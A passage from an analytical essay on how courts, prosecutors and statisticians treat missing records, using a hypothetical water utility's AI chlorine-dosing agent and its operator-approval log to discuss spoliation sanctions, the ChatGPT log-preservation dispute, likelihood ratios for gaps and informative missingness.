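The last two questions lead to different remedies. If the loss harmed the residents' case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting them tell the jury how the log disappeared or stopping the utility from using related evidence. But the judge must find intent to deprive, not just gross negligence, before telling the jury that it may or must presume the entry was unfavourable. If the judge does find that intent, the available measures include this adverse inference and, in the worst cases,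 judgment for the residents without a trial. The judge can impose these measures without separately finding prejudice, but doesn't have to impose any of them.

The two kinds of remedy may differ less in front of a jury than the rule suggests. Jurors who hear for an hour about a clean-up script that nobody switched off may decide for themselves that the utility was hiding something.

Judges seldom have a confession of intent, so they infer it from circumstances. *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), from the federal appeal court that covers New York, requires them only to find intent more likely than not. In the antitrust litigation over Google's app store, people at Google chose to let employees leave their chat history off even after the company had a duty to preserve evidence, and the system automatically erased those chats after 24 hours. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended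 to deprive its opponents of the messages, and he later told the jury in *Epic v. Google* that it could infer the lost messages were unfavourable to Google.

Rule 37(e) covers only electronic information. If the night operator signs a paper approval sheet and the utility loses it, the older and more divided case law still applies. For electronic losses, another Judicature article, *Amended Rule 37(e)*, reports that the committee's note stops federal judges from using state law or their inherent powers to avoid the intent requirement.

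The rule also covers only information that was lost. If the utility never logged approvals, or the operator approved by phone and made no note, the rule does not apply, and the residents can rely only on the inference of omission.

### Routine overwriting and reasonable care

State courts follow their own rules, and many accept negligence as a form of fault. Even then, routine deletion can be acceptable. In *Rosen v. Community Healthcare System* (Molter, 2026), the Indiana Supreme Court sided with a hospital that had let its security system record over video footage.

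Caryl Rosen tripped on a floor mat near the hospital's main entrance. The hospital's video system recorded over old footage after about 45 days. The day after the fall, the security supervisor watched the recordings from three nearby cameras. He swore that only one had captured the fall, and he saved a couple of minutes of its footage, starting when Rosen came into view and ending when she walked out. Her lawyer asked for video of the injury six days after the fall, and the hospital sent the clip and offered to provide anything else he needed. The lawyer didn't reply. Rosen sued about fifteen months later and then argued that earlier footage might have shown the mat already out of place.

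An intermediate appeal court agreed with her. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one, because the trial judge could reasonably have believed the supervisor and doubted that the other footage would have helped. The camera was about 75 feet from the mat, and the picture was too blurred to show much. The majority also asked why the hospital should have realised the earlier footage mattered when Rosen's lawyer had not complained about the clip for more than a year. Justice Goff dissented because he thought a jury should have chosen between the two readings of the facts if both were reasonable.

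The decision is sensible about storage, but the person who decided what was relevant worked for the defendant, and nobody can now check the footage he didn't keep. The same problem would arise with AI logs. An engineer at the water utility might, in good faith, save the ten minutes of logs around 2.14 and let the system delete the rest. If the cause lay earlier, the engineer would have saved the wrong part.

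### How much fault is enough

Courts that look at fault still disagree about how much fault to require. In *Battocchi v. Washington Hosp. Center* (1990), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals set out a graded rule. Two doctors had used forceps, one after the other, to deliver a baby who was born with skull fractures and bleeding inside his skull and later had mild cerebral palsy. His parents and the hospital disagreed about which doctor had caused the worst injuries. A nurse who had watched the delivery was so upset that she added more than a page about it to the chart, although no rule required her to.

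The note then disappeared. A hospital official whose job included reviewing charts for possible lawsuits had taken the original chart from the records department, and it never came back. The hospital suspected that someone had mislaid it during an office move. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could infer the note was unfavourable to the hospital, because the note might have blamed the first doctor, who had already settled. In that case, losing it had hurt the hospital.

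The appeal court held that a judge must let the jury consider an adverse inference if the record's keeper showed gross indifference to, or reckless disregard for, its relevance to a possible claim. If the keeper was only negligent, the judge may decide whether to allow the inference after weighing the degree of fault, the importance of the record and whether other evidence could make the same point. The court refused to shift the burden of proof, unlike the courts in *Valcin* and *Sweet*. Farrell thought the hospital might well have been reckless, but noted that the baby's footprint record and some laboratory reports were also missing, which fits a careless move at least as well as a cover-up. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide how serious the fault was.

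The same court soon found recklessness in another case against the same hospital. *Williams v. Washington Hosp. Center* (Mack, 1991) concerns a cement mason whose doctor found nothing in his injured eye. Months later, a surgeon removed a sliver of metal from it. The hospital argued that the metal must have entered after the first examination, because its entry would have left a visible mark. The patient's expert wanted to show that a long, narrow piece might leave no mark. But a hospital doctor had taken the piece to a laboratory for testing, against the hospital lawyer's instructions, and it was lost there. The lawyer knew this when the trial began but revealed it only on the last day. The appeal court ordered a new trial.

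Nothing in the opinion suggests that the doctor feared what the metal would show. He seems to have wanted to test it, and it may have been as useful to the hospital as to the patient. The adverse inference in *Williams* is therefore hard to defend as an estimate of what the lost evidence would have shown. It makes more sense as a way to make the hospital bear the consequences of a risk it had been warned about, which is close to the reasoning behind the medical presumption.

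Kentucky requires bad faith but makes it easier to prove. In *University Medical Center, Inc. v. Beglin* (Venters, 2011), Jennifer Beglin lost a great deal of blood during an operation. A nurse took 25 minutes to pass the surgeons' order to the hospital's blood bank, and the blood arrived more than an hour after the surgeons had asked for it. Beglin suffered fatal brain damage. The nurse testified before trial that she didn't think she had written an occurrence report, the hospital's confidential form for significant events. At trial she said she had written one and put it in the proper tray. Her supervisor denied asking for it or seeing it, and the hospital could not explain what had happened to it.

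The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer the report was unfavourable, but only if they found that it had existed and that the hospital had lost or destroyed it intentionally and in bad faith. The hospital objected that nobody had proved bad faith. It cited a Texas decision, *Brewer v. Dowling*, in which the court refused to infer destruction merely because a record was missing. The Kentucky Supreme Court disagreed. It held that when a record disappears "utterly without explanation" from one party's exclusive control, jurors may find bad faith from circumstantial evidence, as they may find any other fact, but not if the evidence shows mere negligence, a fire or ordinary file maintenance.

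The court upheld about $5.3 million in compensation and struck out $3.75 million in punitive damages for separate reasons. Nobody knows whether the instruction made any difference, since the jurors did not have to state on the verdict form whether they had drawn the inference. They had reason not to draw it, because on the nurse's own account, the staff's CPR was in the report but the wait for blood was not.

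*Beglin* gives a record-keeper a strong reason to document its deletions. If the water utility can show that its scheduled clean-up erased the entry, the Kentucky court would accept that explanation. Without such an explanation, the utility may have to persuade a jury that it was honest. The hospital and its supporters worried that lawyers would exploit this by claiming that documents were missing when they had never existed. The instruction offers some protection because the jury must first find that the document existed, but in *Beglin* the only evidence of that was one witness who had changed her account.

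In *Pegasus Aviation I v. Varig Logistica* (2015), New York's highest court confirmed that ordinary negligence can justify an adverse inference. The court presumes that evidence was relevant if a party destroyed it wilfully, but if the party was only negligent, its opponent has to prove relevance. A company that carelessly loses an electronic log could therefore face an adverse inference in a New York state court but not in a federal court.

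### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The best-known dispute over deleted AI records is in federal court in New York, where The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They want ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how it used their articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. At a hearing that January, she had suggested that someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. If many users did so, the surviving logs would understate how common this use was, even though OpenAI's own system deleted chats regardless of their content.

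OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October, Wang ended the duty to save new logs, effective late September, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI said the order had never affected customers with zero data retention agreements. The order was a precaution, and Wang could issue it without finding that OpenAI had destroyed anything in bad faith.

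The news organisations made that more serious accusation in July 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting ChatGPT logs. They also alleged that the company had hidden for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

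The alleged deletion falls under Rule 37(e). To get an adverse inference, the news organisations would need to show that OpenAI had a duty to keep the logs, that nothing can replace them and that OpenAI meant to deprive the news organisations of the evidence. A large sample of surviving logs might be an adequate replacement, unless the deleted chats differed from the rest in the way Wang feared. The alleged concealment of search tools falls under other rules on disclosure, not Rule 37(e), because it concerns information that OpenAI still had.

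### The Justice Department's test of reasonableness

Federal prosecutors now have guidance on missing AI records that applies even when no record has been lost. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced a memorandum on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes (a company's internal arrangements for obeying the law) at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memorandum calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a presidential order issued in September requires.

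Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that under a Justice Department memorandum, prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the AI system did. They might ask whether uninvolved staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, or whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If a company chose zero data retention, one of the memorandum's examples, prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the particular use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

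The memorandum does not require anyone to keep a log. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. The memorandum can still matter a great deal to a company under investigation, because prosecutors consider the quality of a compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges.

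Poor records don't usually prove a crime either. Robinson reports that, under most statutes, prosecutors can find a company's controls deficient without establishing the mental state that an offence requires. The memorandum mentions limited exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, which itself requires banks to have certain controls against money laundering. Prosecutors may also give a company credit for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct.

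This approach is also based on fault, but it covers earlier conduct than Rule 37(e) does. Under that rule, a federal judge asks what the utility did with its logs once it could foresee a lawsuit, while a prosecutor can ask why the utility arranged, perhaps years before the accident, to have no logs. The answer helps the prosecutor judge how well the company was run, but it is little evidence of whether an operator approved the dose at 2.14.

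### Privacy reasons for deleting

Some companies have good reasons to choose zero data retention. A hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patients' notes may not want a second copy of them on the provider's servers. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than its purpose requires. In many circumstances, it gives people the right to have their data erased.

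The right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A company that deletes chats on a schedule can therefore be acting properly until a dispute is foreseeable, but may then have to keep the relevant ones. The order against OpenAI was contentious partly because it covered the conversations of many people unconnected with the lawsuit.

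Privacy justifies deleting some records more than others. A patient's conversation with a chatbot could be very personal, but a chlorine agent's log contains sensor readings, pump commands and perhaps an operator's name. If the utility cited privacy to explain keeping none of this, a prosecutor would have good reason to doubt it. A company can also keep a note of who approved an action and when, and delete the conversation around it. The memorandum's question about other evidence seems to encourage this. Robinson says the treatment of retention choices made to comply with privacy laws is something to watch.

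### The advantage of never recording

If only blameworthy losses count, the safest policy for a company that expects trouble may be to record as little as possible. A company that deletes a damaging log during a lawsuit risks losing the case, and it can avoid that risk by never keeping the log. In *Battocchi*, a nurse chose to write down what she had seen, and the hospital had to answer for losing her note. It would not have faced that problem if she had written nothing.

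In *Williams*, the appeal court treated a lost object and an unrecorded step differently. The doctor who first examined the cement mason's eye could not remember doing the test that he said she had omitted, and the file contained no note of it. She testified that she usually did the test but generally didn't write it down. The court ordered a new trial over the lost piece of metal, but attached no special consequence to the missing note. Under the German presumption, the missing note might have mattered more than the lost metal, provided the test was essential.

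The same worry arises in government. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that US agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their AI use. New guidance from the National Archives leaves agencies some discretion. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that using AI does not automatically create a record that an agency must preserve, and that there is no "one size fits all" rule.

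Defenders of the fault-based view can answer that the law should require people to record steps that would otherwise go unrecorded. US agencies already have a general statutory duty to document their decisions adequately, and the EU AI Act's postponed logging rules will eventually cover many high-risk systems. Once such a duty exists, failing to create a record is itself a fault. The Justice Department's approach covers some of the remaining cases, since prosecutors can ask whether a decision not to store anything was reasonable even where no law required storage. Most companies also need some logs to find and fix malfunctions, so recording nothing would make their own work harder. How companies would respond to heavier penalties depends on their incentives, which can't be determined from fault alone.

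These replies don't help the residents if the water utility decided before the accident not to log approvals and no permit or statute required it to. Prosecutors could criticise that decision if they were investigating a federal crime, but the residents are bringing a civil claim and have no lost record on which to base an adverse inference. They could argue that running a dosing agent without an approval log was itself negligent, but they would then have to show that the missing log made them ill, when the cause was the chlorine.

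## The view that a gap is evidence of varying weight

Even where no presumption or penalty applies, a jury may have to decide how much a blank line in an approval log proves. Many statisticians and some scholars of evidence law would say this depends on how often the log has a blank line when an operator did approve. They measure the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio.

### The likelihood ratio of a gap

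The calculation needs two probabilities: the chance of a blank if the operator did not approve the change, and the chance of a blank if the operator did. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the gap:

Likelihood ratio = P(no record | not taken) ÷ P(no record | taken)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If false entries are rare enough to neglect, an approval that nobody gave never leaves a record, so the first probability is 1. The second is 1 minus the capture rate. The formula then becomes:

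Likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − capture rate)

A log that captures half of all approvals gives a ratio of 2, one that captures 90% gives 10, and one that captures 99.9% gives 1,000.

An investigator also needs a prior, the probability they assigned before looking at the log, to work out how likely it is that nobody approved. Suppose the prior chance that the operator skipped this approval is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. With a capture rate of 99.9%, the odds become 250 to 1, and the chance that nobody approved is 99.6%.

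Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the logging service was down at 2.14, in which case even a genuine approval would have left no entry. The chance that a genuine approval left no entry is then 2% plus 0.1% of the remaining 98%, or about 2.1%, which is about twenty times the earlier 0.1%.

Outages and accidents can also have the same cause. A power fault could disrupt a chlorine sensor and stop the logging service at the same moment, or an agent stuck in a loop could send so many commands that the log drops entries. The second-to-last row of the table covers the case where incidents themselves disable the logger 30% of the time.

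| State of the logger at 2.14 | Chance of a blank if the operator approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that nobody approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, with a 99.9% capture rate | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 2% chance of an outage | 2.1% | About 48 | 92% |
| 30% chance of an outage | 30.1% | About 3.3 | 45% |
| Certainly down | 100% | 1 | 20% |

In a civil trial, the residents must show that probably nobody approved. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, they need a likelihood ratio above 4, so the chance of a blank after a genuine approval must be below one in four, which means a capture rate above 75% under the conditions of the incident. In the 30% case the rate is just under 70%, and the residents narrowly lose. A supplier's figure of 99.9% would probably describe ordinary nights, so it wouldn't help them much. Evidence that the logger was running at 2.14 would help them a great deal.

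### What these figures assume

The calculation assumes that policy required a record of this approval, even if the operator gave it by phone, and that entries survive until someone looks for them. If the utility loses 5% of its entries before the investigation, the ratio for a log that originally captured 99.9% falls from 1,000 to about 20.

False entries only slightly weaken a gap as evidence that approval was skipped. Suppose the software stamps "approved" on 10% of the requests that nobody answers. The probability of a gap after a skipped approval falls from 1 to 0.9, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 900. The stamps weaken existing entries as evidence of approval much more, because an entry is then only about ten times more likely after a genuine approval than after a skipped one.

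The outage figures are based on the assumption that a logger failure is unrelated to whether the operator approved. That may be wrong, since a fault that stops the logger could also stop the request from reaching the operator's screen. Suppose operators miss 60% of requests during outages, while the overall chance of a skipped approval stays at 20%. In the case with a 30% chance of an outage, the probability that nobody approved then rises from 45% to 62%.

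The prior is also difficult to choose. It should be based on how often operators skip approval for large night-time changes, because they may treat routine changes differently. It should also account for the accident itself. If operators skip 20% of approvals and unapproved changes are four times as likely to make people ill, then half of the changes that make people ill had no approval. Using a prior of 50% instead of 20% would raise the 45% in the table to 77%.

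Several gaps are not necessarily much stronger evidence than one. A single outage would remove both of two approval entries from the same night, so the chance of two blanks after two genuine approvals is still about 2%, and the ratio for both together is only about 50. An investigator who multiplied 48 by 48 would get a ratio of about 2,300 by treating the gaps as independent.

### The same reasoning in courts and in history

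US courts already admit gaps as evidence under a rule with similar conditions. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, but they make an exception for regular business records. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(7) extends this exception to missing entries, which a party can use to prove that "the matter did not occur or exist" (rule text reproduced in *Weissenberger's Federal Evidence*, Carolina Academic Press, 2021).

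*Absence of Records*, from the UNC School of Government, sets out North Carolina's version of the rule. The organisation must have "regularly made and preserved" records of that kind of matter, and the circumstances must not suggest that the evidence is untrustworthy. The first condition is a rough test of the capture rate. The second would let the utility object that its logger was unreliable that night. But the rule only governs whether the jury may hear about the gap, and the jurors must still decide how much the gap proves.

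In *The Problem of Missing Evidence* (1983), the statistician Dennis Lindley and the Australian judge Richard Eggleston treated the absence of evidence as a fact that a court can weigh by asking how probable the absence would be on each side's account. The philosopher Marcello Di Bello gives the example of a missing video from a Target shop that might have shown a slippery floor. The video's absence would have no value as evidence only if Target were just as likely to try to remove the recording when the floor was slippery as when it was not.

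Di Bello's example concerns inferring that a missing entry was unfavourable, which needs a different ratio from inferring that a step was skipped. This ratio is the chance of losing an unfavourable entry divided by the chance of losing a favourable one. Suppose the utility accidentally loses 5% of all entries, and a manager erases one in five of the remaining unfavourable ones. An unfavourable entry then has a 24% chance of disappearing and a favourable one 5%, so the ratio is 4.8. If investigators had put the chance that the entry was unfavourable at 10%, they should now put it at about 35%. If only a scheduled clean-up script removes entries, the ratio is 1.

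Historians face the same problem when a source fails to mention an event. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) discusses two such arguments from silence. In one, Sherlock Holmes infers that a night visitor was someone the dog knew because the dog did nothing. The other concerns Paul's silence about the details of Jesus's life. The essay concludes that such arguments are best evaluated by the perceived authority of the person making them and the audience's willingness to accept them.

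That may explain why people find an argument from silence persuasive, but a respected expert can still be wrong about a log. If the dog nearly always barks at strangers, its silence is strong evidence no matter who points it out. The essay, subtitled *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, also reports John Lange's 1966 view that arguments from silence are suggestive but never conclusive, and that each needs separate evaluation. Lange hoped that a historian and a probability logician would develop guidelines together.

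The capture rate could be the basis for one such guideline. A modern reader can learn of an ancient event only if a writer knew of it, thought it worth mentioning and produced a text that survived. Similarly, the utility will have a record of the operator's click only if the click reaches the logging service, the service writes the entry and the entry survives. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the capture rate is only 73%, slightly too low for the residents to win with a 20% prior.

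Critics can fairly object, as in the German heart surgery case, that this approach favours bad record-keepers. When an entry is missing, a hospital that records half of its drug doses faces a ratio of 2, while a careful hospital faces a ratio of 1,000. Defenders can reply that the ratio concerns only what happened, and that a regulator can still fine a hospital for keeping poor records.

The reply is less satisfying in a civil trial, where a patient may lose because of those notes. Nance (1991), in *Missing Evidence*, leans towards treating accuracy as the main concern, without denying that other concerns matter. Even on that view, a court might prefer a blunter rule if it led companies to keep better records and so made later verdicts more accurate.

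### Three ways for data to go missing

An auditor who wants to know how well operators review an agent's actions might look only at the entries that exist. Whether this works depends on why the others are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the missing data. Statisticians now distinguish three such processes, or mechanisms.

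Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the data, seen or unseen. For example, a logging service might randomly discard one entry in fifty to save storage. The remaining entries would still be a fair sample.

Data are called "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on data the auditor can see. For example, operators might log fewer reviews at night because they tend to approve changes by phone then. The auditor can correct for this by analysing day and night separately, if the pump log gives the time of every change and the gaps within each shift are unrelated to the quality of the review.

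Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after the auditor accounts for all the visible data. For example, an operator who approved a change without checking the sensor might avoid logging the approval, or a manager might later erase the entry. The surviving entries would then make the reviews look better than they were.

Rubin's paper combined "missing at random" with a separate condition, "observed at random". It did not use the phrase "missing completely at random", as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) explain in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* They also found that later authors used "missing at random" in two senses, sometimes without noticing. Rubin's sense covers only the gaps that actually occurred, which is enough for some analyses of a single dataset. Most later authors applied the condition to every gap that could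 have occurred. An auditor needs this stronger condition for a method to work reliably month after month.

Under the first two of the three mechanisms, the likelihood ratio is 1 once the auditor has accounted for the visible data, so a gap is no evidence about the missing value. Under the third, the ratio can be higher or lower than 1, and statisticians call the missingness informative. A log that has an entry only when someone approves is an extreme case of the third mechanism, because a skipped approval never appears in it.

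### Why the log alone can't identify the mechanism

Suppose 1,000 of an agent's actions needed human review. The records show proper review for 880 of them and improper review for 20, perhaps because the approval came after the agent had acted. The other 100 have no record.

The auditor would see the same log in either of two cases. In one, a fault erased 10% of all entries regardless of what they contained, so about 98 of the 100 missing reviews were proper and two were improper. In the other, operators recorded every proper review but only 20 of 120 improper ones, so all 100 missing reviews were improper.

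Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the problem is general. They took any model in which gaps depend on the missing values and split it into one part that describes the visible data and the pattern of gaps, and another that describes the missing values given the visible ones. Because the visible data constrain only the first part, a statistician can replace the second so that gaps depend only on visible data. The new model fits the log exactly as well as the old one but gives different predictions for the missing entries.

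The entries in a log can still be inconsistent with some narrower explanations of its gaps. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes models that restrict what the observed data can look like. In its example with two yes-or-no variables, the full model needs seven parameters, fewer than an unrestricted description of the observed data, so the data may not fit it. By testing the fit, an auditor could reject one specific account of the gaps, but could not rule out every account in which they depend on the missing values.

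It is also possible to test whether gaps are random. In *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*, Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues (2018) examined laboratory results for 602,366 patients of a Pennsylvania health system. For each of 143 tests, they trained a model to predict from a patient's other results whether that test's result would be present. If gaps were completely random, the model could only guess. It did little better than guessing for only 38 of the tests.

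An auditor could similarly try to predict blank approvals from the time, the dose and the operator. If the predictions worked, the auditor could reject a purely random fault as the explanation. But Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concede that nobody can prove gaps are unrelated to the missing values without measuring some of those values. At the utility, the auditor could check phone records for a sample of the blanks, which would also help measure the capture rate.

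*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a variable to an analysis can introduce bias, even if that variable has no missing values. In the paper's study of changes in sexual identity in a Stockholm health survey, including income moved the estimated effects towards zero.

At the utility, the harmful variable might be whether an engineer opened a fault ticket. Engineers might open one because the log has a gap or because they suspect a bad review. Gaps and bad reviews would then be related among changes with tickets, even if they were otherwise unrelated. To avoid this mistake, Mathur and colleagues recommend choosing variables that cause the gaps or the values of interest. They also want analysts to justify the "missing at random" assumption using the actual causes of the gaps. For an AI log, this means asking engineers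 how entries get lost.

### Medical tests that were informative before anyone saw the result

Hospital records are a good place to study informative missingness, because doctors decide which tests to order. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 and checked whether each was still alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of 272 types of laboratory test, the existence of an order was associated with survival regardless of the result, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the test, including the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind, predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

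White blood cell counts are an example. Of the patients with a normal count from a 4 a.m. test, 85.4% survived, compared with, at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the timing of a test reflects what the doctor already suspected.

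Missing tests alone can be informative too. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) gave a model only a list of which of 36 laboratory tests were missing from each intensive care patient's record. Given one patient who died within 30 days of discharge and one who did not, the model ranked the first as higher risk about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

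For most of the tests in the Boston study, patients whose doctors had not ordered the test had better odds of survival. The maxim "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done" may be correct about such a test, but the gap is a good sign because the doctor probably saw no need for the test. Some AI records could work the same way. If operators write an escalation report only when they are worried, a missing report may mean nothing worrying happened. The nurse anaesthetist in *Kretzer* relied on similar reasoning when she testified that she would have noted any problem.

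These studies mostly concern tests that nobody ordered, so they provide little evidence of how often staff take a step but forget to record it. However, they show that a gap's meaning depends on why people make the record, so a rule that gives every gap the same meaning will be accurate only where its assumption is true.

Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, tested a rule of this kind on data from 105,198 hospital stays. They filled each missing laboratory result with a normal value, on the assumption that doctors skip tests they expect to be normal. Combined with carrying forward a patient's last result, this gave the best predictions among models that ignored the order of events. But they warn that the method is valid only if doctors do skip tests for that reason. The German presumption also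 fills every blank with one value, "not done", and has the same limitation as an estimate of what happened.

### When people know that gaps count

A gap can lose its meaning once people know that someone is interpreting it. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease. A family doctor may not measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient seems healthy, so a missing measurement suggests a low risk. If the doctor learns that the model uses missing measurements this way, she may start measuring cholesterol in more patients. The patients who still have no measurement may then differ from the unmeasured patients in the model's training data.

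Groenwold simulated the effect with two sets of 20,000 invented patients. In the first set, one predictor was missing for about half of them, more often for those at low risk. A model that used the gaps as information ranked a patient who developed the disease above one who did not about 70% of the time, slightly better than the 66% for a model with no missing data, because the gaps also reflected a risk factor that the data did not include. Groenwold then made the predictor missing for a random half of the second set, and the first model's figure fell to 54%, close to guessing. The simulation shows how a useful clue can become misleading without any change in the patients' health, but it can't show how large the effect would be in real clinics.

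Differences between institutions can have a similar effect. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) describes a competition to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The entries did much worse on a hospital system whose data the competitors had never seen, and those that used missing data most elaborately declined the most. In the paper's own tests, simple indicators of missing data improved predictions about completed hospital stays, even at a different hospital. When the model had to make a prediction every hour, as it would in practice, the indicators led to earlier detection but also to so many extra false alarms that overall performance fell slightly.

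Investigators of AI incidents should be careful about using a capture rate from another company, or from before the company under investigation changed its practices. If courts begin to treat blank approvals as skipped approvals, operators may log genuine approvals more carefully, which would make a blank stronger evidence that approval was skipped. But developers might also set their software to mark every request "approved" by default. Most skipped approvals would then leave an entry, making both blanks and entries harder to interpret.

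### Bounds that need no assumption about the gaps

Auditors who accept a range instead of a single figure don't have to guess why records are missing. In the example of 1,000 actions, 880 have a record of proper review and 100 have no record. If none of those 100 had proper review, the true rate is 88%. If all of them did, it is 98%. The true rate must lie between these worst-case bounds, provided the existing entries are accurate.

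A common shortcut is to drop the missing cases and divide 880 by 900, which gives 97.8%. This is close to the upper bound because dropping the missing cases amounts to assuming that those reviews were as good as the recorded ones. A company that reports only this figure is therefore assuming that almost none of its gaps conceal a problem.

The range is always as wide as the share of missing records, here ten percentage points. The auditor can narrow it by finding out what happened in some of the missing cases. Suppose emails and phone records settle 40 of them, showing that 36 had proper review and four did not. The bounds become 91.6% and 97.6%, with no assumption about the other 60.

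Worst-case bounds are much less useful for a single event. The night operator either approved the change at 2.14 or did not, so without further assumptions the probability of approval could be anything from 0 to 100%. A court deciding about one night needs at least a rough estimate of the capture rate.

### Deciding without a measured capture rate

Courts rarely have a measured capture rate, and lawyers may object that figures such as 20% and 99.9% make guesses look precise. That objection is reasonable if a court announces a probability of 92%. The court can avoid it by asking instead how reliable the log would have to be for the result to change, which statisticians call tipping-point analysis.

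It is one form of sensitivity analysis, which varies assumptions that the data can't test and checks whether the conclusion still holds. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) explains why this is necessary. Different models of the gaps may fit the observed data equally well but lead to different conclusions, so a good fit is no reason to choose one over another.

In the audit example, suppose a regulator requires proper review of at least 95% of actions. The company then fails if more than 30 of the 100 missing cases lacked proper review. Only 2.2% of the recorded cases had improper reviews, so problems would have to be more than 13 times as common in the missing cases for the company to fail. That might seem unlikely if a disk failure caused the gaps, but quite possible if the operators chose which reviews to record.

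The table shows how high the capture rate must be, under the conditions of the incident, before a single missing approval record makes it more likely than not that nobody approved. The last column gives the rate needed for 90% certainty, a stricter standard that an investigator might want to meet before accusing an operator of misconduct.

| Prior chance of a skipped approval | Capture rate needed for "more likely than not" | Capture rate needed for 90% certainty |
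|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 94.7% | Above 99.4% |
| 20% | Above 75% | Above 97.2% |
| 40% | Above 33.3% | Above 92.6% |

A judge can apply the middle row by asking witnesses whether the log misses more than one in four of the approvals operators give in conditions like these. An engineer who has maintained the system for years may be able to answer confidently without knowing the exact rate. If the residents' expert thinks the log misses between 1% and 10% of approvals and the utility's expert thinks it misses between 5% and 20%, the court doesn't have to choose between them, because with a prior of 20% the residents succeed on this point under either estimate.

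The method can't settle every case. If one expert says the log misses 10% of genuine approvals and the other says 40%, the tipping point lies between them, and the court has to decide whom to believe. The two sides may also disagree about the prior. If the utility shows that its operators skip only 5% of such approvals, a log that misses 10% of genuine ones is no longer reliable enough to support the residents' case.

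## The view that penalties for gaps can reduce honest recording

When courts and regulators penalize missing records, they also change how people keep records afterwards. Groenwold's family doctor might respond by measuring cholesterol more often, which would probably do little harm. A company that fears a lawsuit can respond in worse ways, such as avoiding tests that might go badly, telling staff not to put problems in writing, or recording approval for something nobody reviewed. Many safety investigators and some economists and company lawyers worry about this, and they would accept lighter consequences for mistakes to get more candid records.

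### The incentive in numbers

Suppose the water utility expects one serious accident and has to decide in advance whether to keep an approval log. Keeping it costs $0.1 million. There is a 10% chance that the log will contain something damaging, such as an approval that an operator gave without looking at the sensor, and a damaging log costs the utility $10 million in court. The expected cost of recording is therefore:

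$0.1 million + (10% × $10 million) = $1.1 million

Without a log, the cost depends on how the court treats the gap. If the gap leads to the full $10 million loss 11% of the time, the utility can expect to lose $1.1 million either way. Recording pays only if the chance is higher than that. In general, it pays when:

Chance that a gap leads to the loss > chance that the record is damaging + (cost of recording ÷ loss)

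Only one percentage point of the 11% comes from the cost of the log, and the rest comes from the utility's own conduct. If careful operation meant that only 2% of logs would be damaging, the utility would be better off recording once gaps led to the loss more than 3% of the time. If 40% would be damaging, the threshold would be 41%. A court that is only mildly suspicious of gaps would therefore get logs from careful utilities but not from careless ones, whose logs investigators need most.

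So far, the numbers support penalties. Under a rebuttable presumption, a utility with a gap in its records might easily lose the case half the time, in which case even a fairly careless utility would do better to keep a log. The difficulty lies in what a manager can do once the log contains a damaging entry.

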